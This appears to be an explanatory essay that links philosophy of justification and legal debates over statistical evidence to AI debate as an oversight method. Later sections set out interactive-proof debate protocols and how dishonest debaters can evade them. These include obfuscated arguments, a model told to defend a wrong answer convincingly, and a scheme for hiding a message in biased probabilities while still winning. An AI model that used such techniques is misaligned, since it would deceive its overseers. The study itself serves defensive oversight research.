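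*Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal* (Aikin 2018) defends Johnson by comparing an expert's position with a listener's. The expert has strong evidence and knows why the listener's objection fails, so she sees no point in discussing it. But the listener thinks the objection is serious. Even though her argument is good, it would not be rational for him to accept her conclusion until he sees why his objection fails.

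Aikin uses the idea of a defeater, new information that removes someone's justification for a belief. If the belief is based on a witness's word, evidence that the witness had a motive to lie removes that support without showing that the belief is false. A reliable video that contradicts the witness gives a reason to think the belief is false. A reply can restore the original support, for example by showing that someone confused the witness with another person, or supply new support, such as a better witness.

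This helps explain the tax example. The man who studied the law is justified whether or not his friend asks him anything. If the friend has read that the tax break covers all older houses, the friend needs an answer to that before he can reasonably accept what the man says. A friend with no such objection might reasonably take the man's word. The need for a defence therefore depends more on the person deciding whether to accept an answer than on the person giving it. Alston can be right about the speaker and Aikin about a listener who has an objection.

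Aikin thinks people may accept a speaker's conclusion before she has answered every possible objection. People stop arguing because they are tired, bored or hungry, or because they agree. He thinks they should be willing to continue if new questions come up, which is a sensible policy for a conversation that can resume.

### Premises chosen to suit the audience

If arguments stop wherever the audience stops asking questions, a speaker can win by choosing premises that the audience already accepts. Frank Zenker raises this objection to Rescorla in *Foundations for nothing and facts for free?* (2011). *OSSA Day 3*, a post on the blog The Non Sequitur about the conference where Zenker spoke, reports his complaint that such an argument can secure agreement without any connection to truth. He also asks why a community's starting points should be justified in one context and not in another.

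Rhode gives "the Earth is flat" as one example of a claim that a particular community might treat as basic knowledge. A speaker in that community could use it to argue that ships which sail far enough will fall off the edge. If anyone asked for support, the speaker could cite the shape of the Earth and nobody would ask for more, so the speaker would have met every challenge even though the conclusion is false.

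Leite can reply that a person's reasons must make the belief likely to be true, given how the world is, and that the audience's acceptance does not settle whether her defence succeeds. He points out that listeners may be stubborn or confused, and that a speaker may be persuasive but ignorant. The objections she must be able to answer also depend on the facts, not only on what her listeners think of. The argument about the ships therefore fails to justify its conclusion, even if everyone present accepts it.

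Rescorla, who separates argument from justified belief, can reply instead that the speaker has done what the audience required without thereby making the conclusion justified. Zenker asks whether such an account implicitly relies on a theory of justified belief to decide which premises are acceptable. Rescorla does have such a theory, but if he used it to rule out the premise that the Earth is flat, a premise would no longer be acceptable just because the audience accepted it.

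Either reply shows that agreement is not the same as justification, but the audience can't use either to recognize its own mistakes. People who believe that the Earth is flat will think its flatness is an excellent reason to stay away from the edge, even if they are trying to apply Leite's standard. To discover their mistake, they need someone willing to present evidence that does not depend on their agreement, such as the fact that a ship has sailed around the world.

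### Where a limited debate has to stop

None of these philosophers was writing about AI debate, so what follows is an inference from their arguments. A debate with a limited number of turns must stop at claims that the judge accepts without further argument, and the verdict can be no better supported than those claims. If the judge accepts a false premise, a flawless defence of the claims that rest on it will not make the verdict reliable.

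Some stopping points are better than others. In the number-adding example, the judge could add 5 and 8 herself, much as Bronner's listener could look at the watch. Because the debaters were rivals, she accepted the totals that neither disputed. A judge might also accept a claim because it seems obvious to her, in which case its standing depends on whether her background beliefs are true. Zenker's objection is most troubling here, because rewarding debaters for winning in training could teach them which premises the judge finds obvious, whether or not they are true.

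An opponent can help by giving the judge a reason to doubt such a premise. Leite requires a defence to withstand objections that are actually good, even if the audience has not thought of them. A capable opponent can raise these objections, but has to do so before the turns run out, and the judge has to recognise that they are good.

The turn limit also makes the choice between Rescorla and the foundationalists matter more than it does in ordinary conversation. Rescorla can call the regress harmless partly because a speaker who stops answering a persistent questioner may still be justified in her belief, but a debater who stops answering may lose. If debaters had to defend their claims against every bare challenge, a dishonest debater could use up the honest debater's turns by repeatedly asking why. Requiring challengers to give reasons for doubt would make this tactic harder, but a false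 premise that the judge found obvious would then stand until the opponent produced evidence against it.

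## Why would a court refuse a verdict that is probably correct?

Courts also have to end an argument and decide between the two sides. Michael and colleagues compared AI debate with adversarial litigation, in which each party's representative is a "zealous advocate" who tries to win by any strategy the rules allow. In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that their claim is more likely to be true than not. Courts often refuse to rule for the side that is probably right when the only evidence is a statistic, even though this standard seems to require it. Scholars have argued for decades about whether courts should refuse.

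### The gatecrasher case

In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagines a rodeo where 1,000 people are in the seats but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The organisers sue A for the price of admission. Both sides accept the figures, so the probability that A did not pay is 0.501.

Cohen thought it plainly unjust for A to lose when there was a 0.499 probability that he had paid. The organisers could also bring the same case against everyone else in the seats. They might then recover 1,000 admission fees after admitting that 499 people had already paid.

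Cohen blamed the assumption that legal proof follows the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to one. Under that rule, a weak case for A means a strong case for the organisers. Cohen wanted courts to judge the strength of each side's case separately. Both cases are weak here, because A has little to show that he paid and the organisers have little to show that he didn't.

He also quoted a Massachusetts judgment from 1940. The judge said a court could not conclude that an undescribed car from the current year was coloured just because coloured cars outnumbered black ones among that year's models. The evidence had to produce "actual belief" in the claim.

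### What refusing costs

*Agent Orange Meets the Blue Bus* (Nesson, 1986) gives another standard example. A driver swerves at night to avoid a bus speeding down the middle of the road, and hits a tree. He cannot identify the bus, but he proves that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road. *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* (Shaviro, 1989) argues that the driver should win. If 80% is the only reasonable estimate of the probability that the bus was the company's, a verdict for the driver carries a 20% risk of injustice and a verdict for the company carries an 80% risk.

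The stronger the statistic, the more wrong verdicts a court reaches by refusing to rely on it. The table shows how many verdicts would be wrong if a court heard many identical cases and either always or never found against the defendant. The stadium case, in which only ten of 1,000 people bought tickets, comes from *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012).

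| | Wrong verdicts if the court relies on the statistic | Wrong verdicts if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rodeo, 1,000 cases | 499 | 501 |
| Blue bus, 100 cases | 20 | 80 |
| Stadium, 1,000 cases | 10 | 990 |

Cohen's rodeo is therefore an easy case for his side, since refusing the evidence adds only two wrong verdicts in a thousand. Anyone who would also refuse the evidence in the stadium case has to accept 980 additional wrong verdicts in a thousand.

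Shaviro extends the argument to criminal trials, where a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. If it is 19 times worse, a court should convict when 19(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, where *p* is the probability that the defendant is guilty. This means convicting when *p* is above 0.95. In an example of Nesson's, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other hides in a shed, and nothing shows which prisoner hid. Each prisoner therefore has a 0.96 probability of being guilty. Convicting all 25 would produce one wrongful conviction, which is as bad as 19 wrongful acquittals, while acquitting them all would produce 24 wrongful acquittals.

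Many people would still hesitate to convict. They might say that the court would be gambling with the prisoners' liberty, or failing to treat them as individuals. Shaviro thinks such objections amount to a wish to make the risk of error less obvious, which he calls "squeamishness". Relying on eyewitnesses with the same 4% chance of being wrong would send just as many innocent people to prison.

Nesson found the pattern puzzling. In *Prison Yard (1979)*, a page of Harvard teaching material, he points out that a judge might let a jury decide a case with only two prisoners in the yard if the prosecutor had some other circumstantial evidence. Guilt could be much less probable in that case than in the one the judge would throw out.

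### Verdicts about what happened

According to Nesson, a verdict has to be an acceptable statement about an event. A court applies rules of the form "given that this happened, that follows", so it first needs a conclusion about what happened. The market share shows that a blue bus probably injured the driver, but Nesson thinks we can accept this without being satisfied that a blue bus did injure him. The evidence concerns all accidents with unidentified buses and would support every other driver's claim equally well.

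He worried that the public would see a verdict on such evidence as only "a bet based on the evidence". *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015), which quotes this remark, replies that all evidence is ultimately probabilistic. A verdict that relies on a witness's testimony is also a bet, with odds that nobody has stated.

Nesson also concedes in a footnote that a 95% probability might be enough in the blue bus case, whereas 55% would be a problem. This weakens his explanation, because a company's 95% share of the buses is no more specific to a particular accident than a 55% share. The amount of doubt must therefore matter as well as the kind of evidence.

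Nesson's main example is the case of John Lilley, a soldier who handled the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam and later died of leukaemia. The judge rejected a doctor's opinion that dioxin in the herbicide had caused the illness, because no acceptable study of veterans had found such a link. Nesson thought that a jury should have been free to accept the doctor's opinion. But he also imagined that a conclusive study was due in two years, and suspected that any court would in that case hesitate to rule for Lilley, because the study might prove the ruling wrong. He thought a court that had ruled against Lilley for lack of proof would not be bothered if the study later supported him.

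Nesson did not want courts to decide such cases out of fear of being proved wrong. Still, his example shows that a verdict can be acceptable because nobody can blame the court for it, even if it is more likely to be false. Public acceptance is therefore a poor guide for someone who mainly wants correct answers.

### Sensitivity to the truth

Enoch and colleagues compare two cases. In their version of the bus case, the Blue Bus Company owns about 70% of the local buses. In the other case, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as one of the company's. Courts usually accept the witness's testimony and refuse the market share as evidence, although the risk of error seems to be the same. Enoch and colleagues look for a difference in how the two kinds of evidence are related to the facts.

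Enoch and colleagues find the same pattern in lotteries. Someone who holds one of a million tickets does not know that hers has lost until she hears the result, however poor her chances. If she reads in the newspaper that another ticket won, she does know, even if the newspaper is fallible and the chance that she has won is also one in a million. The difference is that if her ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number and she would have believed she had won. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false.

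Suppose 100 buses cause accidents, 70 of them blue and 30 red, and the witness gets the colour wrong for three in ten buses, whether blue or red. A court that relies on market share always finds against the Blue Bus Company, so it is wrong in all 30 red cases. A court that relies on the witness alone is wrong in nine red cases and 21 blue ones. Both courts make 30 mistakes, but if a red bus caused the accident, the first court always blames the wrong company, while the second probably won't.

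The philosopher Martin Smith has a related explanation. If a witness turns out to be wrong, we expect there to be a reason, such as bad light. If a court relied on the market share and was wrong, there is nothing to explain, because it expected to be wrong 30% of the time. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) argues that both explanations implicitly rely on the idea that evidence should support a specific account of the crime. We expect a particular causal process to connect a witness's statement to the event, but we do not expect this of a statistic about a group.

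These accounts explain why statistical evidence seems inferior, but a court might still have reason to use it. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. System A convicts only when the court has knowledge or sensitive evidence. System B does not meet this standard, but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues think choosing A would be a kind of fetishism. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) remain sceptical about letting theories of knowledge determine legal policy.

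### A reason to buy a ticket

Enoch and colleagues instead defend the courts' suspicion by considering what people do before they reach court. They adapt legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's argument about evidence of bad character. When someone is deciding whether to commit a crime, his past record is already fixed. If courts convict people because of their records, he has less to lose by committing the crime.

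John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and courts convict on that basis, they will convict him even if he pays. If few are, the statistics will help clear him even if he climbs the fence. His own choice hardly affects the percentage, so the threat of punishment gives him almost no reason to buy a ticket.

Suppose a ticket costs $20 and the fine is $100. If the court fines everyone in the crowd, John pays $120 if he buys a ticket and $100 if he doesn't. Now suppose the court relies on a camera that identifies 70% of the people who climb the fence and wrongly identifies 10% of those who pay. John then pays an average of $70 if he climbs the fence and $30 if he buys a ticket.

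The law gives John a reason to pay if the court will not punish him if he pays. After he has climbed the fence, the same fact is that the court would not have punished him if he had paid, which makes his conviction sensitive. Enoch and colleagues therefore think that courts should care about sensitivity because it affects behaviour, even if they should not care about knowledge.

The table's count of ten wrong verdicts assumes that the crowd's behaviour stays the same. If the ten who bought tickets learn that paying does not protect them, they may climb the fence next time. A court that finds against all 1,000 people will then make no mistakes, even though its own rule removed the ticket buyers' reason to pay.

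Statistical evidence does not always have this effect. If the Blue Bus Company had to pay for every accident with an unidentified bus, it would still save money by driving carefully, because fewer accidents would mean fewer claims. Its smaller rivals would have less reason to be careful, since they would not pay for such accidents. Enoch and colleagues accept that incentives are more complicated for companies and repeat offenders. They also note that evidence of motive seems to raise the same problem as evidence of character, but worries people less. Where incentives are not at stake or other practical reasons outweigh them, they see no practical reason for a court to refuse a reliable statistic.

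Enoch and colleagues can explain why courts accept DNA evidence even though it is statistical. They think it is sensitive, because investigators would probably not have found the defendant's DNA at the scene if he had not committed the crime. They also think it does not weaken a would-be criminal's reason to obey the law, because he rarely knows in advance whether investigators will find DNA that matches his own.

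### Courts and debate judges

These legal arguments are about courts, so applying them to AI debate is an inference. The closest match in debate is the judge who ruled for 54 because the first speaker is usually honest. Her verdict, like one based on market share, was not sensitive.

However, a verdict can be sensitive without being verified. In debates run by Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech, so the researchers showed the judge each round's speeches only after both debaters had finished. Otherwise, a judge could have ruled against the slower debater without reading either argument. Her verdict might have been sensitive, since the other debater would probably have been slower if the other answer had been correct, but she would have checked none of the reasons. This method would also stop working once dishonest debaters learned to write faster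 or honest ones learned to wait.

The comparison fails because a court and a debate judge owe different things to the parties. A may have paid for his seat, and a verdict against him would take his money because of what other people did. An AI debater that loses because first speakers are usually honest has no comparable complaint. Cohen's point about injustice therefore has little force in AI debate, as do the objections about gambling with defendants' liberty or ignoring their individuality. A judge may owe something to the person who will rely on the answer, but that person mainly needs it to be correct.

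Courts also have a default, so A wins if the organisers fail to prove their case. A debate judge who must choose between two answers has no such default, unless the rules let her abstain or give a probability. *On the Significance of Batting Averages and Strikeout Totals* proposes a rule for civil trials that is closer to this kind of debate. The court would compare the two parties' stories and rule for the more plausible one, even if both are implausible. A debate judge who used this rule would have to reward one of the answers even when both were wrong.

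The argument about incentives also applies to training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) suggests that AI systems could acquire traits such as honesty through reinforcement learning if the debate rewards those traits. Incentives affect John only if he predicts what the court will do, but training can change a debater even if it predicts nothing. If a judge always sides with the first speaker, debaters have no incentive to be honest, just as John has no incentive to pay if the court fines the whole crowd.

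This concern does not arise for someone deciding what to believe from a debate between models that are no longer learning. She has the same reason as the parents choosing System B to prefer accuracy. If she knows that first speakers are honest nine times out of ten, she should take this into account, even if it does not verify the answer.

But she needs a reliable figure, and the bus and stadium examples simply provide one. Elsewhere on the Harvard page, Cohen argues that a verdict is not like a bet, because people must be able to settle a bet by something other than the evidence they used to set the odds. Michael and colleagues had an answer key, so they could score their judges' probabilities and measure how often the judges were right. For questions that nobody can yet answer independently, a developer would have to estimate the debaters' honesty from questions that people can check, and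 the debaters might behave differently on harder questions.

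## Can a judge check an answer without understanding why it is true?

A judge who has no answer key, and no reliable figure for how often debaters are honest, has to find her evidence in the debate itself. Irving and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, argue about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to one inference about "the free functor". They agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor must therefore be unique.

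The judge does not know what these terms mean, but she can see that the conclusion follows, so she rules for Bob. Alice cannot go on to reject one statement after another, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

Irving and colleagues were unsure whether this would work with real people. They asked whether people are good at checking sentences full of words they do not understand, and whether a debater could sneak in a step that only looks logical. For example, a term might change meaning from one premise to the next. The judge would probably miss this, so she would depend on the opponent to point it out.

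### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists study a similar situation in interactive proofs. A powerful prover, who may be lying, tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions before deciding.

In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to her, and a prover says they are different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can always tell. If they are the same, he can only guess, and he has one chance in 1,024 of guessing right ten times in a row. After ten right answers, she has good reason to believe him, although she still cannot see the difference.

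An interactive proof needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier will probably accept it.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier will probably reject it, whatever the prover does.

Neither is worth much without the other. A verifier who accepts everything has perfect completeness, and one who rejects everything has perfect soundness.

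In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A polynomial amount grows like a fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube, rather than doubling with every added symbol. The verifier needs only polynomial time, even when solving the problem directly would apparently take exponentially longer.

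### Debate between perfect players

Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle the same class of problems. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, which reads the question and the debate and answers yes or no, and then looked at what H can decide as the debate gets longer.

| Statements in the debate | The answer is yes if | Problems H can decide |
|---|---|---|
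| None | H says yes to the question | P, which H can solve alone |
| One, by Alice | Alice has a statement that makes H say yes | NP, where H can check a solution it could not find |
| Two | Alice has a statement to which Bob has no successful reply | The next level up |
| Polynomially many | Alice can win however Bob replies at each turn | PSPACE |

The last row corresponds to the formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), where q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements and H is the judge. The formula is true when Alice has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, with H accepting at the end. Any problem in PSPACE can take this form, so each has a polynomial-time judge whose verdict is always right if both debaters play optimally.

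A debate judge is like a beginner watching two professionals play Go. The beginner cannot tell whether an opening move is good, but she can check that the players follow the rules and count the score at the end. The full reason why a move is good is the whole tree of possible games, and she sees only one of them. If the players are strong, the result of that game is evidence about the move, but it is conclusive only if both players are perfect, because then neither could have done better by playing differently.

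Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and did not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. Optimal play may also require the honest debater to do an exponential amount of computation to find the right reply, which no real system could do.

### Debate between limited players

Another limitation of Shamir's theorem that matters for AI is that the verifier needs the exact code of a program that checks solutions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks such as drafting a contract, where people have to judge whether each passage is right. Nobody can write out human judgement as a program, so a verifier can only consult it as a black box, and Shamir's theorem is false for computations that include a black box.

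Brown-Cohen and his co-authors avoid this problem by making two provers compete. They call their method doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest prover and the judge. The honest prover needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the computation is.

In the simplest version, human judgements never vary. Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step using the earlier results it depends on. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so an honest Bob can find such a step by doing the computation himself.

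Real people disagree, so the main protocol uses probabilities. Alice claims that a set of instructions, carried out by people, would give the answer yes with probability at least 2/3. Bob disputes this, and they go through the computation one step at a time.

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out as 1 rather than 0, given the earlier results it depends on.
2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
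3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, they record a 1 for this step. Otherwise they record a 0. If Alice had said 0.75, a result of 0.3 would give a 1.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then samples that step many times, putting it to human raters if it is a matter of judgement. If the observed frequency is too far from Alice's figure, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.
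5. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the result of the final step as the answer.

The random numbers in step 2 come from cross-examination, the term Brown-Cohen and his co-authors use for letting each debater question a separate copy of the other that cannot communicate with the original. This prevents either debater from choosing its number based on the other's, so the result is truly random if at least one of the numbers is.

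Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Her instructions include leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and says that a rater would find such a flaw with probability 3/4. Bob stops the debate, and the judge asks raters about that study alone. If close to three-quarters of them see the flaw, Alice wins.

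If Alice's claim is true and she plays honestly, she wins with a probability of at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If the claim is false and Bob plays honestly, Alice wins with a probability of at most 2/5. These margins are small, but the judge can repeat the debate and side with whoever wins more often. By a rough calculation, the honest side has about a 98% chance of winning most of 101 independent debates.

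The guarantee depends on how much small errors add up. Suppose a plan passes only if 1,000 judgements are all yes. If each is yes with probability 0.9999, the plan passes about 90% of the time. If each probability is 0.001 lower, it passes about 33% of the time. A dishonest debater could therefore change the answer by shifting the probability at every step by an amount too small for the judge to notice.

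Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If each judgement's probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. K is over 570 in the plan with 1,000 judgements, but only about 1 if the instructions are to pick one judgement at random and use it as the final answer. The number of samples the judge needs grows with the square of K, so the protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

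The theorem shows that the number of samples the judge takes does not increase with the length of the computation, but the number can still be large. With the constants printed in the protocol and K equal to 1, the judge would take about 20 million samples of the disputed step. A practical version would have to accept rougher estimates.

### What the judge has checked

When Bob stops the debate, the judge checks only Alice's probability for the disputed step, taking the earlier results as given. If that probability is right, Alice wins the whole debate, although the judge has directly learned only that one accusation was false.

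When Bob lets the debate finish, the judge checks nothing, so strictly speaking her verdict is unverified, even though the theorem applies to it. She accepts the answer because an honest Bob would probably have stopped the debate at a bad step. The verifier with the two balls can catch a liar without help, but the debate judge depends on Bob being honest and able to find the error in a false claim.

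The judge checks what people would say about a step, and they may be wrong. If most raters would overlook a flaw in a caffeine study, Alice is right to predict that they will, and the judge will uphold her figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to deal with systematic mistakes in human judgement. They assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument. Without the second assumption, a dishonest debater may be able to use an obfuscated argument, which is long and contains a flaw that even a capable opponent cannot locate.

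In their plan, the models continue to debate after training, but no human takes part. The user trusts Alice's output as long as Bob does not object, and so relies on the threat of a check that nobody carries out any more.

### A person reviewing one model

Someone who questions a chatbot usually has no Bob, so Zhang and colleagues ask what guarantees she can have if she does the checking herself and sometimes makes mistakes. In their conference-schedule example, she picks a requirement at random and compares the model's reply with the original records.

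To count as evidence, a check must have a known limit, *q*, on how often it passes a false claim, whatever the model outputs. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, the limit rises to 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), since a mistake might let a false claim through. She starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this higher limit after every passed check. She accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. She rejects the claim if any check fails.

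Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. If the claim is false, the probability that the judge ever accepts it is at most δ, even if the model adapts its replies to her questions. If the claim is true and she has time for enough rounds, the probability that she accepts it is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probability that the model replies adequately and the probability that she checks correctly. Only this second guarantee requires an honest model.

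Suppose each independent random check has a 10% chance of exposing a false claim, and the reviewer makes no mistakes. A false claim then has a 90% chance of passing one check and a 0.9⁴⁴ chance, or about 0.97%, of passing 44. A reviewer who accepts a claim only after it passes 44 checks will therefore accept a false one less than 1% of the time.

Now suppose she carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, and every mistake makes a true claim appear to fail. The probability that she makes no mistakes in 44 checks is 0.99⁴⁴, so she accepts a true claim only about 64% of the time. She also needs a 45th check to allow for mistakes that favour a false claim. To accept true claims 90% of the time, she would have to make no more than about one mistake in 420 checks.

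Stronger checks help the judge much more than greater care does. If each check exposed a false claim half the time, she would need only seven checks. With the same 1% error rate per check, she would accept a true claim about 93% of the time.

A 1% risk of accepting a false claim does not mean that an accepted claim is 99% likely to be true. If a model made 990 false claims and ten true ones, a reviewer who checked each claim 44 times without making a mistake would accept all ten true claims and about ten false ones. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the evidence score is not the probability that the claim is true.

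Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would need more than 300 passed checks to accept a schedule with 100 requirements at a 5% risk of false acceptance. With 200 checks, she could check every requirement twice. The method works best when any false claim would fail a large share of the possible checks.

### Small checks and large ones

Zhang and colleagues use matrix multiplication to illustrate the case for small checks. A model gives the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers, and the reviewer wants to know whether it is right. She could multiply the matrices herself or use Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and compares the results. The check takes much less arithmetic and catches a wrong product at least half the time.

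The comparison allows a 5% risk of accepting a wrong product and a 10% risk of rejecting a right one, and gives full multiplication and Freivalds checks the same total effort. Under its assumptions, the reviewer does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so the risk of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2%. Five small Freivalds checks reduce this maximum to 3.3% and have at least a 91.1% chance of accepting a right product, so only they meet both targets.

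This result depends on the figure Zhang and colleagues assumed for how hard the full multiplication is for a person. When they halve that figure, the full multiplication also meets both targets, with a 3.4% risk of accepting a wrong product and a 96.6% chance of accepting a right one. They have not measured how reliably people carry out either method. They also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

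### Simulations with two models

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model defended an answer and another questioned it. They counted how often the questioner accepted the original answer unchanged. They used the 198 difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection.

| Questions | Defender and questioner | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
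|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

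On the science questions, acceptance by Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini was a good sign that an answer was right. The Gemini defender gave too few false answers for a useful estimate. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check these claims and so may have challenged only what it partly understood.

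In a separate test on the science questions, Sonnet was told the right answer and instructed to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases. The number rose to 18 when Sonnet was also told to keep up a convincing defence and that its questioner was a smaller model, but the difference could easily be chance.

None of these runs tests the two guarantees, because the questioners did not carry out prescribed checks with known limits and could accept an answer without asking anything. The results suggest that a questioner that is useful on one set of questions may not be as useful on a harder set.

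### Being convinced and convincing others

The colour-blind verifier becomes convinced that the balls are different colours without finding out which is red. Computer scientists call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. They check this by asking whether she could have produced an equally realistic record of the exchange without the prover. Here she could, by tossing a coin ten times and writing the right answer beside each result.

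For the same reason, her record will not convince anyone else. A friend who reads it cannot tell whether she ran the test or made the record up. She is convinced because she knows she tossed the coin in secret and that the prover had no other way to learn the result. The friend has to trust her or repeat the test. Some zero-knowledge proofs produce a record that others can check, but they need a source of randomness that everyone trusts.

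Like the visitor to Chicago who asked a passer-by for directions, she has good grounds for her answer but cannot defend it to someone who doubts her word. If the friend asked why the balls look different, she could only describe the test.

An ordinary debate transcript gives later readers more than this, since they can repeat the judge's final check, such as adding 5 and 8 in the number-adding example. But they cannot tell from the transcript whether the debaters were rivals or had agreed in advance which mistake to expose. Similarly, someone who sees 44 passed checks of a schedule has to trust that the organiser drew them at random rather than letting the model choose them. To convince others, a judge needs evidence of how she ran the exchange as well as a record of what the debaters said.

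### Winning arguments that convey something else

A zero-knowledge proof limits what the verifier learns beyond the claim, but debate has no such limit. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study how a debater could exploit this while the verdict stays correct. In their example, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe. Any of several sets of true evidence would show this, and she chooses the one that suggests the owners neglected maintenance. The judge correctly rules that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody asked her to assess and which the opposing debater, Bob, had no reason to dispute.

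Holland and his co-authors give a debater two objectives. The task objective, Φ, measures success at the official task, such as winning the debate. The latent objective, Ψ, measures some other effect of the exchange. A strategy is task-admissible if its expected score on Φ is at least some threshold γ. Task-admissible latent optimisation means choosing the task-admissible strategy with the highest expected value of Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight the debater gives to the latent objective.

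The latent objective they analyse is hidden-hypothesis disclosure, which is the amount of information, in bits, that everything the judge sees gives about some hidden fact, beyond what the question already revealed. It measures what someone could work out from the exchange, whether or not the judge notices. Because it concerns real information about the hidden fact, it does not directly measure whether the debater has misled the judge. For that, they suggest measuring how close the judge's beliefs come to those the debater wants her to have.

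A correct answer can carry a message. Suppose someone asks a machine to find any marked entry in a long list. The machine could favour the second half if a hidden fact is true and the first half if it is false. Every answer would be correct, but someone who knew the code could guess the fact with better-than-chance accuracy.

Holland and colleagues apply the same idea to the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. At each step, Alice estimates the probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the hidden fact is true and subtracts it if the fact is false. The judge sees these adjusted probabilities only if Bob stops the debate, but she does see the 1s and 0s generated from them, and a 1 is slightly more likely if the fact is true and slightly less likely if it is false.

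If the bias Δ is small enough, an honest Bob will rarely object, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of what the computation would give. The information disclosed grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the initial uncertainty about the hidden fact. Doubling the bias discloses about four times as much per step, but a large enough bias will lead Bob to stop the debate and win.

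The leak is slow in this model. When K is 1, the bias that Holland and colleagues prove safe for Alice is less than 1/2,400, so she would need a debate with millions of steps to disclose most of the answer to one yes-or-no question. Their proof also assumes that no step is close to certain, because she has little room to bias a step that is. The calculation shows that a leak is possible, but the kind of leak in the bridge example seems more likely in practice, because a debater can convey much more at once by choosing between whole pieces of evidence.

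### An extra check for persistent bias

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob make another kind of challenge, in which he claims that Alice's figures have drifted in one direction over the last W steps, even if no single figure is wrong enough to lose her the debate. The judge then samples all W steps and averages the differences between her own estimates and Alice's figures. She keeps the plus and minus signs, so random errors tend to cancel out and a constant bias remains. Alice loses if the average difference is too large.

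With this check, an honest Alice defending a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5. If Alice instead adds a constant bias of at least 1/(*d*√W), where *d* is 150 times K, rounded up, she wins with probability at most 1/150. The judge has to examine four times as many steps to halve the smallest bias she can reliably catch.

The new guarantee requires many samples. Holland and colleagues prove that certain biases are safe for Alice under the original rules. These biases are all smaller than 1/(16*d), so the new guarantee covers none of them unless W is more than 256. With the printed constants and K equal to 1, a challenge over 256 steps would take about 11 billion samples, compared with 20 million for a single disputed step. The debaters do no extra sampling at each step.

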